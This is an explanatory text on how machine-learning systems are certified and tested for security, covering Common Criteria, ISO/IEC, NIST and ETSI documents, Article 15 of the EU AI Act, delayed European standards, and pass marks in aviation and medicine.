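Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, from firewalls to smart cards. For each product, the developer writes a "security target" listing the threats the product should resist and the functions that protect it. A laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national authority issues a certificate.

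A protection profile adapts the method to one type of product. Governments or groups of users write these profiles to set out the threats, assumptions and security functions that every product of that type should cover. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* includes a South Korean profile for firewalls, issued in 2008 and archived in 2019, and a US profile for antivirus software on workstations, issued in 2007 and archived in 2011.

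Certificates usually carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. The same scale applies across domains, so a firewall and a smart card can both reach level 4. The level mainly measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. The makers of two level 4 products may have claimed resistance to very different threats.

Windows 2000 shows that a high certification level can provide little assurance of security. Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars to get it certified at level 4 in 2002. The protection profile assumed that users were not hostile and that the system needed protection only against accidental or casual break-in attempts. The certificate covered only one version, with a particular service pack and one further patch. It was therefore weak evidence of the security of a computer connected to the internet, or of the same system after its next update.

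Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) points out that a Common Criteria laboratory checks the developer's claims about a product, but the standard does not require the product to be secure. Modest claims are easier to meet. At a workshop on machine learning and computer security, recorded in the National Academies' *Wrap-Up Discussion*, Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa said that this kind of certification has many pitfalls. He suggested requiring sellers to disclose what their products contain, including their AI components and facts about the underlying data. That would help buyers judge where poisoned data might have entered, but it wouldn't measure the damage.

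The most useful part of Common Criteria for machine learning may be its point scale for the effort an attack takes. Evaluators add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. In version 3.1 of the evaluators' manual, an attack scores 10 if it takes an expert (6 points) a month (4 points) with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access (0 points each). If that is the easiest attack the evaluators can find, the product resists attackers with "basic" potential, the lowest of four grades. If they find an attack that scores 9 or less, the product gets no grade.

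These points could describe an attack on a spam filter as easily as one on a smart card. They would also help account for the fact that poisoning 3% of the training data is easy in one domain and nearly impossible in another. But they depend on the evaluators' judgement and can go out of date even if the product stays the same. For example, if an AI agent let a beginner carry out the expert's attack in a day, the attack's score would fall from 10 to 0.

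### Standards for machine learning

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, draws on more than 200 documents and covers 40 common algorithms. It concludes that nobody had tested the protections specific to machine learning in depth or standardised how to apply them, and it calls for benchmarks of how well they work. It also warns that some protections reduce performance, so the right choice depends on the context.

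Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from a Luxembourg government site, reports that the main international committee on AI had published 44 standards and had 48 in development as of July 2026. Three of the committee's projects deal directly with security or suitability.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part sorts assessment methods into three kinds. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods prove a property for a whole range of inputs, and empirical methods rely on people judging trials. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, but the user still has to decide which property to prove and over what range of inputs. Because the series applies only to neural networks, a bank comparing one with a random forest would need another method for the forest.

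ISO/IEC 4213 comes closest to an official set of domain-independent metrics. The first edition, published in 2022, defines accuracy, precision, recall and many other measures for classifiers, and sets out what testers should report with them. The committee is working on a new version that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation. The formulas are the same whether a classifier detects tumours or spam, but the tester must choose metrics that suit the application. When the events to be detected are rare, the wrong metric can make a poor detector look good.

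ISO/IEC 25059, first published in 2023, is a quality model, a structured list of qualities that a system may need. It takes an existing list for ordinary software and adds several qualities, including robustness, transparency and the user's ability to control the system. An organisation could use it to check whether its idea of suitability leaves out anything important. The committee is revising this standard too.

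In the United States, NIST has published two voluntary documents that many other organisations use. The 2025 edition of its catalogue of attacks provides shared names for attacks and defences. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation selects metrics for its most significant risks, evaluates and documents security, and records any risks that it cannot measure. This last step is useful because a reader might otherwise take a missing result as a sign that nothing was wrong. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

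ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. Developers must test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and the organisation that deploys a system must test it before use. Both must also rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use, rather than rely on a published score. They must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard gives no attack budget or acceptable success rate. It lets the deploying organisation choose protections according to their cost and its own tolerance for risk.

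ETSI's documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They recommend using independent security testers but do not require it. Requiring it would have been better, at least for systems that can do serious harm, because outsiders have often defeated defences that passed their designers' own tests.

| Document | What it provides | Metrics | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | Describes several; the user chooses | None |
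| ISO/IEC 4213 | Rules for measuring and reporting performance | Defines many; the user chooses | None |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | A list of qualities | None | None |
| NIST catalogue of attacks | Names and definitions | None | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A process | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses |
| ETSI baseline requirements | A process and a set of protections | None | None |

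An organisation that follows all six documents will probably have tested its system more carefully than one that follows none. But its customers still need the test report to find out which attacks the system withstood.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Among the systems it allows to be sold, it regulates "high-risk" ones most strictly. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess whether people can repay a loan or perform a safety function in a medical device. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

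The article contains no numbers, but providers (the companies that develop the systems and put them on the market) must state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and any other relevant performance metrics. The paragraph that sets out this duty does not mention cybersecurity.

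The Act also uses "robustness" differently from most research on attacks. In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a broken sensor or unexpected input. Attacks come under cybersecurity, where the article lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. So under the Act, what researchers call robust accuracy is mostly evidence about cybersecurity. A provider who tested a model only with random noise would have covered the robustness requirement but not the cybersecurity one.

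Article 9 goes a little further by requiring providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. This stops providers from waiting until after the test to pick the metric that looks best, but they still set the thresholds.

Suppose two companies sell software that assesses loan applicants. One reports that 95% of its software's decisions stay the same when an applicant falsifies one field, and the other reports 80% when an applicant falsifies any five. Both may have met thresholds they set in advance, but a bank still couldn't tell which product is more secure. A company could also choose plain accuracy, which is a poor measure when few borrowers fail to repay. A regulator could object that accuracy is not a relevant metric for such a product, but would have to argue this separately for each product.

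A vague requirement has advantages. A fixed limit on pixel changes would not apply to loan applications, and any list of attacks in the law would soon be out of date. The drafters left the technical detail to European standards, which experts can revise more easily than a law.

### The missing European standards

If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects.

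Work on the standards is late, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional shortcut that lets a draft skip the final vote if it passes the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting. Any comments from the enquiry then go into the next version of the standard instead of the first. This speeds up publication, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

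| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Registered as a separate project in August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Registered as a separate project in August 2026 |

The first of these standards to appear therefore concerns how a company organises its work, and the ones about measurement are still to come. Accuracy and robustness originally shared a document. An earlier entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, Germany's standards body, describes it as a set of general requirements plus a method for adapting them to particular domains. DIN now lists accuracy and robustness as separate projects, both of which began on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness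 framework* describes the accuracy standard as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to contain pass marks for hospitals or banks.

The cybersecurity draft is much further along. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack listed in Article 15. Its testing chapter covers poisoning, evasion, confidentiality and red teams, and has a separate clause on assumptions about what the attacker knows. A provider who follows the draft will take much the same steps that Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2014, from examining the system's circumstances and likely threats to running a test.

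The draft is supposed to include "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection achieves its goal. These are unlikely to be numerical limits for each domain, since the clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with parts of at least three others. The introduction also states that a protection's effectiveness depends on the data, the model and the environment, and it doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure instead, as long as it justifies the change in its documentation. That flexibility is sensible for a random forest, because methods designed for neural networks can't be applied to it, but assessors need enough expertise to recognise a poor justification.

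The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 15.

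A high-risk system can also meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. A system that falls under that law automatically counts as meeting the requirement if it satisfies certain conditions. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This may save paperwork, but someone still has to decide what level of protection is required.

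The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act look much more like protection profiles. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) describes 17 drafts from August, covering 17 product categories, including network equipment and connected household devices. They set minimum security features, such as secure default settings and the ability to receive updates after sale. These standards can be so specific partly because it is easier to check whether a router has such a feature than whether a model resists evasion.

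### What a sector can add

The AI Act allows for sector-specific rules. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, where product law already gives at least equal protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The European Union has also moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

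When the European Commission makes aviation rules, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account, but it does so in light of the sector's technical features and leaves the existing authorities in charge. Those authorities use a numerical scale, which the AI Act lacks, to link the severity of a failure to how often it may happen. On large aeroplanes, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must have an average probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. For a failure that would seriously reduce safety margins and could kill a few people, the limit is one in ten million per hour of flight.

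Such limits are possible because everyone in the sector agrees on the unit, an hour of flight, and on what a crash means. It is still very hard to test whether a system meets them. If a system runs for N hours without failing, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. Showing that the rate is below one failure per billion hours would require 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

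Aviation authorities therefore don't ask for a measured failure rate for software. They require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more serious, so much of the evidence about software concerns how it was developed, even though the sector has precise numerical limits. Those limits apply to accidental failures. Attackers don't strike at random, so a probability per hour has no clear meaning for a deliberate attack, and aviation rules treat that risk separately.

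Medicine gives a clearer example of a pass mark for a learned model. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, on the basis of a trial at ordinary primary care clinics. Before the trial, the developers set targets of detecting at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clearing at least 82.5% of the others. The software achieved about 87% and 90%.

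These targets would make no sense for a spam filter, and even another eye disease might need different ones. The authorisation was also limited to photographs from a particular camera. Because the scope is so narrow, a doctor gets a figure measured in conditions like her own, which the general standards can't provide. The trial was good evidence that the software suited its task, but none of the targets covered deliberately altered photographs, so it didn't show whether the software could resist an attack.
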